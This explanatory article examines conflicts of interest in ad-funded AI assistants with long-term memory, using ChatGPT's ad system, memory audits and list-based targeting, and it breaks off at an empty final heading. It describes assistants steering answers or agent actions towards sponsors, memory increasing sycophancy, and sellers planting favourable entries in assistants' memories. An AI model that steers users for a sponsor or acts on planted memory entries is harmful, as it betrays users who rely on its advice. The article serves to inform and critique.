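# Conflicts of interest in AI assistants that remember their users and are paid for by advertising

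## What the conflict of interest is

An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue any text it is given. People use assistants to answer questions, get advice and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Many assistants now have long-term memory, which keeps information about a user from one conversation to the next. Several also earn money from sellers. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, began showing ads to users of its free and cheapest plans in February 2026, and Microsoft and Google sell ads around their own assistants and AI search results. A company whose assistant has both memory and advertising holds a detailed record of the people who ask it for advice, and takes money from businesses that want to influence them.

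Suppose a woman tells her assistant in March that she has two credit cards she cannot pay off. In August she asks it how to cover next month's rent. The company that runs the assistant sells advertising, and one of its advertisers is a lender that offers personal loans. She wants the cheapest way to stay in her home. The company earns something if she clicks on the lender's offer, and under some contracts it earns more if she borrows. (The case is hypothetical. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) allow personal-loan ads from approved US advertisers, but keep all ads out of conversations that reveal housing instability or serious financial hardship.)

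The company in this story has a conflict of interest because it stands to gain from advice that is worse for the person advised. The standard definition comes from medicine. A 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine described a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's health, and a fee from a drug maker is a secondary one. For the assistant, the primary interest is the woman's finances and the secondary one is the lender's money. The conflict is a tendency towards bias, so it can exist without anyone misbehaving, as *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* points out.

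*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* reserves the term "conflict of interest" for people who make expert judgements on behalf of others who rely on them. A car dealer's interest in selling cars, which every buyer knows about, is not enough to count as one. It therefore matters whether an assistant's maker is more like a car dealer or a doctor. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that it is more like a doctor, who is a fiduciary, meaning someone who has discretion over another person's interests and has undertaken to act for that person. On Lange's account, the company gives this undertaking through the product's design rather than a contract, because it presents the product as attentive to the user and invites her to rely on it. Lange thinks this applies even to a general-purpose assistant once somebody has used it for months and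 entrusted it with personal details.

Lange's full claim goes further than current law. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), chatbots currently owe their users no fiduciary duty and could put an advertiser first without the user finding out. But the definition of a conflict of interest doesn't require Lange's full claim. People ask assistants for advice and rely on the answers, which puts the company in an adviser's position however courts eventually rule.

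### Conflict, bias and harm

The conflict exists before the assistant answers. Biased advice would be a further step, such as an answer that puts the loan first and leaves out that she could ask her landlord for a payment plan. This is usually called steering, which means changing an answer, a recommendation or an action to serve a seller or the company, to the user's detriment. Biased advice may not leave her worse off, since she may ignore it and ring her landlord anyway. A bad outcome does not prove bias either, because a model with no advertiser behind it can also give poor advice about money.

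Lange's standard is stricter than the medical definition, which treats a conflict as a risk to manage. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong lies in the basis of the decision, not its result. By that standard, a company that lets its revenue influence how its assistant treats users is already in breach, even if every answer so far has been excellent.

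Even if one does not accept this, the distinction matters for evidence. A company's price list for advertisers is enough to establish the conflict. Establishing bias requires comparing the answer with the one the same user would have received if no advertiser had been paying. Harm is harder still to establish, because it depends on what the user did next and how much worse off that left her.

### How a company shapes an answer

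A company has closer control over its assistant than most firms have over a human adviser. When a user sends a message, software combines it with other text and passes the result to the model. The combined text usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the company has written and the user normally does not see. Any notes retrieved from memory come next, then the conversation so far and the new message. The model generates its reply from all of this.

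A personalised answer is a reply to a text that includes facts about the user. The reply about rent can take account of the two credit cards and warn against more borrowing only if the cards are in the notes.

A company can also use a single sentence in the system prompt to ask the model to favour a sponsor, and models often comply. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 models, when softly nudged, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. The researchers supplied the nudge themselves, so the result is evidence of how models respond to such instructions, not that any company has given them. OpenAI states in its user guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot alter the model's responses.

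### How online ads are sold

Online advertisers mostly pay in one of three ways. They can pay per thousand views, known as CPM (cost per mille). At a CPM of $20, a single view earns two cents, whatever the viewer does next. They can pay per click (CPC), so an ad nobody clicks earns nothing. Or they can pay a commission, which is a fee or a share of the price, only when somebody buys the product or, for example, takes out the loan. The company's income depends least on the user's behaviour when it is paid per view, and most when it is paid by commission.

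An auction usually decides whose ad appears. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes ChatGPT's as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. The guide does not give the formula, but the textbook version multiplies each bid by a score for how well the ad fits, and the ad with the highest result wins. The winning advertiser pays only as much as it needed to beat the runner-up.

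In an invented example, the lender bids $5 a click and has a relevance score of 0.4, giving a product of 2.0. A budgeting app bids $3 with a score of 0.8, giving 2.4. The app wins despite its lower bid and pays $2.50 a click, because 2.50 × 0.8 equals the lender's 2.0. Weighting by relevance partly protects users, because a rich advertiser cannot simply buy its way into every conversation, but it also makes information about the user worth money.

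### Where the money can enter

Advertisers can influence the user through a labelled ad beside the answer, the answer itself, an action such as a purchase, or gradual changes in her preferences. This list roughly restates, in plain language, the four tiers of commercial influence in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026), which are ordered by how hard the influence is to detect. The paper's first tier covers every explicit mention of a product, so it includes brand names in the answer as well as labelled ads. Its second tier covers framing.

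If the lender's name appears in a box under the answer with the word "Sponsored", the woman can discount it as she would a poster. A sponsored recommendation inside the answer is harder to discount, even if she suspects it, because she cannot see which option the assistant would otherwise have recommended. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* raises the same difficulty with a holiday, where the assistant might pick an airline because it suits the traveller or because the company behind the assistant gets a kickback for every mention.

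Framing can benefit advertisers without naming any product. The answer might treat the missing rent as a temporary shortage of cash, which people often borrow to cover, when the real problem is that she can no longer afford her flat. Every lender gains a little from that, and no particular sentence can be marked as an ad. In one of Qiu and Mei's examples, a user complains of fatigue and the answer dwells on vitamin deficiencies instead of habits, which benefits the supplement makers paying for it. Qiu and Mei know of no established way to price this kind of influence. They suggest that the natural buyers would be trade associations and dominant firms, which profit when a whole category sells more.

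The conflict can also affect actions when the assistant is an agent, a system that uses outside tools to carry out tasks rather than only returning text. An agent told to "sort out the rent" might open an application with one lender without checking any others. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) imagine an AI travel agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. Qiu and Mei think this goes further than anything in search. A search engine that favours its own services still lists rivals lower down the page, whereas an agent that calls only one booking site removes the others from consideration. Payment per action or a share of the revenue best fits this kind of conflict.

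Influence on preferences would be slower. If months of replies present borrowing as the ordinary response to a tight month, the woman may come to see it that way too, and no single conversation would show it. Qiu and Mei concede that there is little direct evidence of any deployed product doing this for money. They rely on related research, such as studies of biased models shifting people's political opinions. Researchers have shown, mostly in experiments, that the deeper tiers are feasible, but the major products that Qiu and Mei surveyed in May 2026 kept their ads labelled and visibly apart from the answer.

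Commercial influence on an assistant does not always involve a conflict of interest for the company that makes it. For example, a seller can plant text on its web pages so that assistants recommend its camera. This may steer the user just as badly, but the assistant's maker gains nothing from it, and assistants without ads are exposed too. Conversely, a company that steers users towards its own products has a conflict even if no advertiser pays it. Genasci Smith and colleagues see this incentive in Amazon's shopping agent, whose users do not learn how it weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

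### What memory changes

A search engine that works from a single query has only a few words to go on. This suits advertisers, who bid on keywords because a fixed keyword represents something the searcher wants. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that what a user wants shifts during a chat, so the company's software has to infer it as the conversation goes on. With long-term memory, the software can also use conversations from months earlier. Search companies keep histories too, so the difference is one of degree, but those histories are lists of queries, while the woman's message in March described her debts in her own words.

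In the invented auction, suppose the system can now use that account, and the lender's relevance score rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Its $5 bid now scores 3.5, which beats the budgeting app's 2.4. The lender wins and pays about $3.43 a click, whereas the app paid $2.50. Although nobody raised a bid, the company earns more per click because its system had stored the fact that she was in debt. She now sees an ad for a loan instead of a budgeting tool. OpenAI confirms that when a user has personalisation and memory switched on, past chats and memories can inform which ad she sees.

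Memory can also affect an assistant's answers. *Beyond Similarity*, a 2026 study of memory in personal AI agents, measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user where the task calls for a balanced reply. The average failure rate was 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. These figures show that stored information can pull an answer away from what the task requires, but they do not show commercial bias, because they concern agreement with the user's stored beliefs.

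The woman in the example at least disclosed her debts herself. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to a user's email, calendar and bank records could infer financial distress from data it gathered for unrelated errands, even if the user never mentioned it.

The Institute of Medicine grades the severity of conflicts of interest by how likely undue influence is and how serious it would be. As *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* summarises it, the likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the scope of the commercial relationship and how much discretion the professional has. The seriousness depends partly on what is at stake for the person relying on the advice. An ad-funded assistant has a conflict of interest even when it suggests a soup recipe, but the conflict hardly matters because so little is at stake. Memory plausibly raises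 the value of the secondary interest, since a well-matched click is worth more, and it brings in matters where the user has more at stake.

### The case for ads

Somebody has to pay for the computing that chatbots use, and Simon observes in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* that most people do not pay for a chatbot and many probably never will. Xu and colleagues cite more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users. According to Total Retail's *OpenAI to Test Ads on ChatGPT*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a "last resort" in 2024 but said he would accept them if nothing else could give everybody access. OpenAI argues along similar lines in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads help fund better free and low-cost plans, and that users who dislike them can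 pay for a higher plan or accept fewer daily messages on the free one.

Ads can also be useful in themselves. Someone comparing budgeting apps may be glad to learn of one she had missed. Qiu and Mei, who are wary of advertising, accept that people with limited time and too much information can benefit when a system shows them relevant products. Lange's duty of loyalty allows a company to make a profit.

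OpenAI also promises "answer independence", meaning that its answers are the same as they would be if no advertiser paid. If that holds, advertisers' money affects only the labelled ads, and the conflict is much less dangerous. But the promise may not hold under commercial pressure. The day after OpenAI introduced pay-per-click ads, Battelle (2026) argued in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* that advertisers can now compare OpenAI's results directly with those of Google and Meta, and that if its ads perform worse, the company will have to change its products until they perform better. Before Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, built an advertising business on search, they predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" (quoted in Simon).

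These arguments are based on incentives and do not show that any answer in ChatGPT has changed. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had no impact on its consumer trust metrics, but this does not show that the answers are unchanged, since users would keep trusting biased answers if they could not see the bias.

Dropping ads would not remove every conflict. A company funded by subscriptions still gains when users stay, and Lange counts retention among the interests that can set a developer against its users. Dropping ads would also disadvantage the woman with the rent to pay, because she is among the people least able to afford a subscription. A free assistant could help her more than most people, but she would also be hurt more if its advice favoured the lender.

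## What assistants remember about a person

The woman in the example mentioned her two credit cards once, in March. A language model itself retains nothing between conversations, so the company's software has to save her message in some form, find it again and copy it into the model's input before it can affect an answer in August. Long-term memory is mostly stored text plus rules for handling it, and those rules differ between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

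### How information gets into memory

Assistants can use much more than what people type to them. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and the region. Google lets people connect its Gemini assistant to their email, calendar, documents and photos, and to their activity in Search, Maps, Shopping and YouTube. 9to5Google (2026) found in June that Gemini's voice mode had begun to use past chats too.

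OpenAI's first version of memory, launched in April 2024, was a list of short notes. The software wrote each note during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Users could read the list, but the notes went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the method that has since replaced it. A background process goes through many past conversations and keeps rewriting a summary of the user, without anyone asking it to. Once July has passed, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In June 2026, OpenAI began moving paying US users to a much stronger version and promised it within weeks to users of the free and Go plans, which carry ads.

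Under the 2024 system, the woman's cards would have entered memory only if the software had selected them for a note at the time. The background process can combine a debt she mentioned in March with a remark about overtime in May into an account of her finances that she never gave all at once.

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, sorts what it saves into topics during the chat, and the user can open, edit or delete each one. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves things unprompted but leaves out health, race, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. It never stores financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Anthropic's examples of sensitive subjects do not include money trouble, so Claude might well save information about the woman's debts.

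When an assistant is connected to apps such as email, it can use the messages already there, so nobody has to decide to save anything. Google leaves these connections off until the user turns them on (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*).

### How it reaches a new answer

Stored text has no effect until the software retrieves it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant material only when that is likely to improve the answer. On paid plans, Claude can search old chats, and the search appears as a step in the conversation.

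Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that many times over, according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026). The model therefore runs searches, and the software selects and condenses the results until they fit, which Google calls "context packing". If a user asks for restaurants near their hotel, Gemini might find the hotel booking in recent email, look up earlier restaurant reservations to learn what the user likes, and use both to write its list.

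In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print the profile of him that the software was adding to his new chats. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) quotes it at length. The profile covered his home town of Half Moon Bay, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans, along with things he had never told the assistant, including his phone model, the age of his account, how often he used it and what share of his recent messages counted as "good interaction quality". He had first noticed the feature when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and ChatGPT added a Half Moon Bay sign in the background. OpenAI has since rebuilt the system, so the profile reflects how it worked in 2025, but it shows that an assistant's memory can include how users behave as well as what they say.

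OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with a shopping question. A user asks what to buy so that automatic flash will work with their underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist of parts that have to be compatible. With the user's camera, housing and lights in memory, it recommends one particular trigger and gives the product code. The second answer is much more helpful, but it also brings the user much closer to a purchase, with fewer alternatives in view. A seller would pay most for influence at that point.

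### An audit of 2,050 entries

The most detailed evidence of what a deployed assistant has kept comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The study relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They requested their histories from OpenAI and donated them for $5, plus $2 for a survey.

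Dash and colleagues searched the histories of 80 of these people for every use of the tool that writes saved memories. They found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80. Users had explicitly asked for 84 of them, or 4%, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a request. The researchers detected requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed oddly worded ones, and the true share of unrequested entries may be slightly lower.

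They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them and the law's "special categories", such as health or religion, in 7%. These figures are rough, since the model agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries. The 28% is probably too low, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, and every entry belonged to somebody's account.

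The results look worse when counted by person, with about 54% of participants having special-category data in memory and 35% having entries about their health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not save such details unless asked. On its current help page, OpenAI says only that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

Of the entries, 52% contained psychological information, meaning something about what the user wanted, felt, believed or intended. Desires appeared in 73% of these and emotions in only 14%. Dash and colleagues contrast this with older advertising platforms, which mostly sort people into broad interest groups. One entry, which would be very useful to a company selling health products, recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

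The entries were mostly accurate. GPT-4o rated 77% as things the user had said or paraphrases of them, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. A request for "bands like Nirvana", for example, had become "User likes Nirvana". Some of the apparently unsupported entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access.

The sample is small and unusual. Nearly three quarters of the 80 participants were men, almost all lived in the United States or Europe, and all were regular users willing to share their chats for a few dollars. People with more to hide may well have declined. More importantly, the audit covers only the saved-memory tool, not the background process that OpenAI has since made central to the product. Dash and colleagues did test what a tool that recorded more might collect, by training open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and applying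 them to messages in general. The share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

### What can be inferred beyond what was said

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish memory, the facts a system has extracted, from inference, the conclusions it can draw from them. If someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a model can make plausible guesses about her job, her health and her relationship with her manager, even though she has described none of them. Holiday plans can reveal income. A model can also infer mood. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which language models detected depression, stress or suicidal thoughts from people's writing.

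The company doesn't have to store these conclusions, because the model can draw them again whenever the underlying facts are in its input. The woman might check her memory settings and find entries about her cards and her rent, but none calling her financially desperate.

Memory also changes what people later reveal. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users with profiles from US census data, covering 24 attributes such as income, disability and health insurance. A language model played each user through 80 sessions with an assistant that either could or could not use its memory. At intervals, the researchers had the assistant's model guess all 24 attributes from the accumulated record. By the later sessions, it guessed more attributes correctly when the assistant had used memory, and the gap generally widened over time.

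The extra exposure came from the assistant's ordinary attempts to help. In 38% of its replies, the assistant with memory carried forward something from an earlier session, often as an assumption, and users tended to confirm it or let it stand. A hint about changing shifts could become a recorded fact about somebody's work. Refusing to answer did not protect users either. When they declined to discuss their health insurance, the next guess shifted towards "not covered" by 33 percentage points, and refusals about income shifted guesses towards the lowest two bands by 11 points. Correcting a wrong guess also reveals the attribute. These users were simulated, though a pilot with eight human participants suggested the same pattern. Kaneko and colleagues also found that telling the assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes removed nearly all of the extra exposure and kept most of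 the gain in quality.

Inferences can also be wrong. Venkatachary admits that Gemini may infer that a user likes heavy metal from concert tickets bought for a brother, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner who has left.

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from their own histories. The participants were, on the whole, more curious than distressed. They were generally comfortable with OpenAI making and using such inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers using them.

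### What users can see and delete

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let users inspect memory, switch it off and hold temporary chats that add nothing to it. Deleting a fact is harder, because it is often stored in several places. The table draws on the companies' help pages.

| What the user does | What remains |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT: deletes a chat | Any saved memory made from it |
| ChatGPT: deletes a saved memory | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
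| ChatGPT: selects "Don't mention this again" | The information and its source |
| ChatGPT: turns off reference to past chats | The chats and saved memories; what the system had derived from the chats is due for deletion within 30 days |
| Gemini: disconnects an app | Anything from the app that appears in past chats |
| Gemini: deletes the chats | The original in the connected app |
| Claude: deletes a chat | Memory entries made from it |
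| Claude: pauses memory | All existing entries, unused until the user resumes |

To remove her debts from ChatGPT, the woman would have to delete the saved memory, the chat from March, and any later chat or file that mentions them. If her email is connected, she would also have to deal with the messages there. She could not rely on the summary of what ChatGPT remembers to find every mention, because OpenAI says it may omit details. The list of sources below a personalised answer may also be incomplete. Willison complained in 2025 that the old list of notes had let him see and control what went into the model's input, but the automatic profile did not. Some users can still switch back to the list.

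Unless the user opts out, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models. Google does not train Gemini directly on anyone's inbox, according to Venkatachary, but it does train on prompts and replies, and on the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped produce those replies. Woodward adds that Google first takes steps to filter or obscure personal data in the conversations.

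"Your memories are only visible to you," Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's personalisation team, said in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). He was promising that no one else could read them, but this did not limit how OpenAI could use them, and the company now uses them when choosing ads.

### Entries planted by sellers

Some sellers have tried to add favourable entries about themselves to assistants' memories without paying the assistant's maker. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had found about 50 distinct attempts in 60 days, including attempts to have a company remembered as a trusted source. The attempts came from 31 companies, one of which sold security products. All were real businesses rather than criminals, and they spanned 14 industries, including health and finance.

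Microsoft counted attempts to plant entries in assistants' memories, not how many succeeded. The results varied between assistants and over time as the makers improved their defences. An entry that gets through can influence every later answer on the subject, long after the user has forgotten where it came from. She can delete the entry if she finds it, and it is easier to find in a list of separate notes than in a summary that leaves things out.

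## How ads and commerce enter today's assistants

Sellers can pay OpenAI to reach ChatGPT's users instead of planting anything in its memory. When the company began its ad pilot on February 9, 2026, it required advertisers to spend at least $200,000. About three months later, any US business could open an account and bid for clicks, according to the trade site PPC Land. Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising* mentions reports of $100 million in annualised ad revenue within six weeks. That would be half a percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts at $20 billion.

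OpenAI publishes separate explanations of its ads for users and advertisers. Together they give enough detail to trace a single ad from a user's message to the advertiser's report.

### From a message to a click

The woman with the two credit cards asked in August how to cover her rent. Under OpenAI's policies, that conversation should carry no ads because it reveals serious financial hardship. A week later, she might ask ChatGPT for seven cheap dinners. OpenAI shows ads only on its Free and Go plans (Go is its cheapest subscription), so the software has to check her plan. It also has to check her age, since OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. OpenAI estimates age partly from signals such as the hours when someone uses ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. Temporary chats have no ads either.

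OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about personal health, mental health, politics and hardship, but a request for dinners involves none of these. OpenAI does not state on its help page whether it can later use something she disclosed in an excluded conversation to choose an ad beside a recipe. If it can, the exclusion protects her from a loan ad only while she is talking about the debt.

The software now looks for ads that fit. Each advertiser has supplied a card with a short title, a description, an image and a link. The advertiser can also write "context hints", which are ordinary sentences about what it sells, who might want it and when. Users see the card but not the hints. OpenAI tells advertisers that hints guide the matching without guaranteeing a place in any particular conversation, so hints are looser than the keywords they buy on search engines.

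*CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) reproduces a real case in which the question "How can I build muscle?" brought up an ad for high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company. The question does not mention food, but ChatGPT's answer discussed protein, which probably explains the match. An ad can fit the model's answer as well as the user's question. Letting the answer influence the ad is compatible with OpenAI's promise that ads do not affect answers.

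Zhang and colleagues also measured how much hints help an advertiser. For each question, they ranked a pool of about ten competing ads, then added hints to one ad and ranked the pool again with everything else unchanged. Across more than 1.19 million comparisons, hints raised an ad by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places, depending on the kind of ads. They also made an ad 5 to 14 percentage points more likely to come first.

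The researchers used their own ranking software because OpenAI's is not public. Only one ad in each pool had hints, so an advertiser whose rivals also write them may well gain less. The researchers also did not check whether the ads that rose in the ranking were more relevant to the question, which is what affects users. A relevance score should stop a rich advertiser from buying its way into every conversation, but here the advertiser writes some of the text that produces the score.

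Hints can describe people as well as products. One strategy in the experiment listed groups of customers by their background or circumstances. Hints about customers and their goals won first place most often in three of the four set-ups where a language model did the ranking, though the average differences between strategies were small. A lender could try describing "people who run short before payday" and rely on OpenAI's software to recognise them.

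The ads that fit go into the relevance-weighted auction. Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, or they can ask for conversions, which are purchases or other actions they want from a visitor. In one common arrangement, an advertiser that asks for conversions still pays by the click, while OpenAI's software favours users who seem likely to act. Billing by the click therefore doesn't show that the software is optimising for conversions, since two clicks may cost the same even when only one leads to a sale.

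The winning ad appears below the answer with a label, and ChatGPT shows only one ad unit at a time. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is ready. By default, the chat model does not receive the ad. The woman can ask about it by selecting "Ask ChatGPT", which copies the ad into the conversation. Later chats may then refer back to that exchange. Clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, but OpenAI records the action in a separate ad history. Some ads also let her message the advertiser, which sees only what she writes to it.

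Qualifying advertisers can name phrases they do not want their ads to appear near. OpenAI's list of user controls includes no equivalent, so the woman can hide one lender's ad but cannot opt out of ads in conversations about debt.

If she clicks, she lands on the advertiser's website. The advertiser's dashboard counts views, clicks, spending and conversions. Views and clicks refresh about every fifteen minutes, while spending can lag by seven or eight hours. OpenAI states that advertisers never receive chats, memories, names, email addresses or precise locations. But advertisers can add a tracking code to the link so that their own software can identify which ad a visitor came from. Suppose a meal-kit company has written hints about people on tight budgets. When the woman clicks that ad and enters her name to order, the company can guess what sort of conversation she came from, even though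 OpenAI has sent it only totals.

### What the ad system may use

OpenAI gives users two switches for ads, in addition to its memory settings. "Personalize ads" controls whether ads draw on anything beyond the current conversation, and "Past chats and memory" controls whether that includes stored information.

| Setting | What can inform the ad |
|---|---|
| Personalised ads off | The current conversation, general location and language |
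| Personalised ads on, past chats and memory off | The same, plus the user's earlier reactions to ads |
| Both on | All of these, plus past chats and memories |
| Ad-free option on the Free plan | No ads, but fewer messages and no image generation or deep research |

With both switches on, the woman's request for cheap dinners can bring up an ad chosen partly because of what she wrote in March. With both off, she still gets ads, but only contextual ones, which depend on the current conversation. She can look up which ads she has seen and which topics OpenAI has used to choose them. She can also delete this record, which may take up to 30 days to leave OpenAI's systems.

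When personalisation is on, OpenAI counts "personalized model responses" as part of the current conversation. Suppose ChatGPT remembers a user's debts and introduces its dinner suggestions as meals for somebody paying off two credit cards. The assistant has now put the debts into the current conversation, where the ad software can use them. OpenAI promises that switching off past chats and memory stops both from informing ads, but its help page does not explain how it treats a memory that has already appeared in an answer.

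Personalised ads were not initially offered in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The United Kingdom, where OpenAI launched ads in August, is not named in the exception.

The ad-free option costs no money, but users have to look for it. They open the ad controls, choose to change plan and then select "Reduce message limits". If they later run out of messages while trying to continue, ChatGPT may show a banner offering a paid upgrade or a return to ads. Go subscribers pay for their plan but still see ads, and they cannot use this option. To avoid ads, they must either pay more or go back to the Free plan and select the option there.

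### How the rules changed during 2026

In February OpenAI said that when several advertisers matched a conversation, it would first show "the one that is most relevant to your chat". By October it was telling users that its ad system selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and that when several ads are eligible, it ranks them by relevance, advertisers' bids and other factors.

OpenAI does not define "outcomes", but the word probably means clicks and conversions, since advertisers can ask the system to aim for those. The February text does not prove that money played no part at the time, because it described a test with a limited group of large advertisers. Even so, the two rules can produce different ads. In the invented auction from the first section, the budgeting app had a relevance score of 0.8 and the lender 0.4. The app always comes first under the February rule, but under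 the textbook formula, if the app bids $3 a click, the lender overtakes it by bidding more than $6.

OpenAI's stated principles stayed the same when the ranking changed. It still promises to put user trust and experience ahead of revenue, and not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT.

The exclusions also became narrower. The February announcement kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The October wording drops "regulated" and changes "health" to "personal health". This fits a change in who may advertise. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun accepting some health and finance advertisers, and that its ad rules had changed four times since March. These advertisers must meet stricter criteria, and their ads still may not appear beside personal health conversations.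 The new wording seems to allow a health company's ad beside a general question about nutrition, but no ads should appear beside a question about the user's own symptoms.

OpenAI's February test of ads in ChatGPT covered logged-in adults in the United States. In March it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and on August 11 it launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Under its October rules, people who use ChatGPT without logging in can also see ads, but only those suitable for all ages.

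Advertisers also began to send information back to OpenAI. In February OpenAI described reports on views and clicks. To count conversions, it has to learn what people do after they leave ChatGPT. By May it offered advertisers tools for this, including a pixel, a small piece of code on the seller's website that reports visitors' actions. According to The Keyword, the US privacy policy of April 30 states that OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers to measure how well ads work, and that it shares limited identifiers, such as cookie and device IDs, with marketing partners. OpenAI turned marketing cookies on by default for free users.

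None of this breaks OpenAI's promise to keep conversations from advertisers, because that promise concerns data leaving the company. But if the woman orders the meal kit, OpenAI may learn about the purchase too. A company that can connect conversations with purchases is well placed to learn which conversations come before a sale.

### Ads aimed at lists of people

The February announcement also mentioned "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". In October, Joseph Cox's article *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (2026) showed how much targeting OpenAI now allowed. For the article, the news site 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT. In both, it told users that OpenAI hires people to read chats, and linked to its own reporting on the subject. In the context hint, it asked for people interested in privacy or in current technology and AI.

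While setting up the ads, 404 Media found that an advertiser could also upload a list of people's email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs. Advertisers can upload addresses and phone numbers as they are or hashed, which means converted into a code that is always the same for the same address or number. OpenAI looks for matching accounts, and the advertiser can then aim its ad at them. PPC Land had described the documentation for this feature months earlier. One file can hold up to five million entries, all of one type, and the advertiser cannot edit the list afterwards.

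The main safeguard is a minimum number of matches. An OpenAI spokesperson told Cox that advertisers can target a list, or adjust their bids for the people on it, only if at least 25,000 entries match ChatGPT users. If a third of the addresses belonged to users, the advertiser would need a list of about 75,000. Advertisers can use a list with fewer matches only for exclusion, such as keeping an ad away from existing customers. The spokesperson added that OpenAI deletes the files after processing, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear. Advertisers also cannot see which individuals matched, according to the fuller version of the reply in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked whether, like Meta, it hashes the addresses that advertisers upload in plain form.

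Cox acknowledges that customer lists are fairly standard in online advertising. Combining them with conversations is new. A lender could, for example, upload the addresses of 60,000 people whose loan applications it once turned down. If 30,000 of them use ChatGPT, the lender can bid more to show them ads, and OpenAI's software picks the conversation. The ad then draws on both what the lender knows about their finances and what they are asking ChatGPT that evening, though neither company needs to show the other its records. The minimum of 25,000 prevents an advertiser from singling out one person, but it does little to protect large groups of people with the same weakness.

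Users would have trouble learning about this from OpenAI's help page. It mentions advertisers' "targeting selections", but does not include uploaded customer lists among the user signals used to choose an ad. It also does not explain whether turning off personalised ads removes a user from those lists.

### What outsiders have observed

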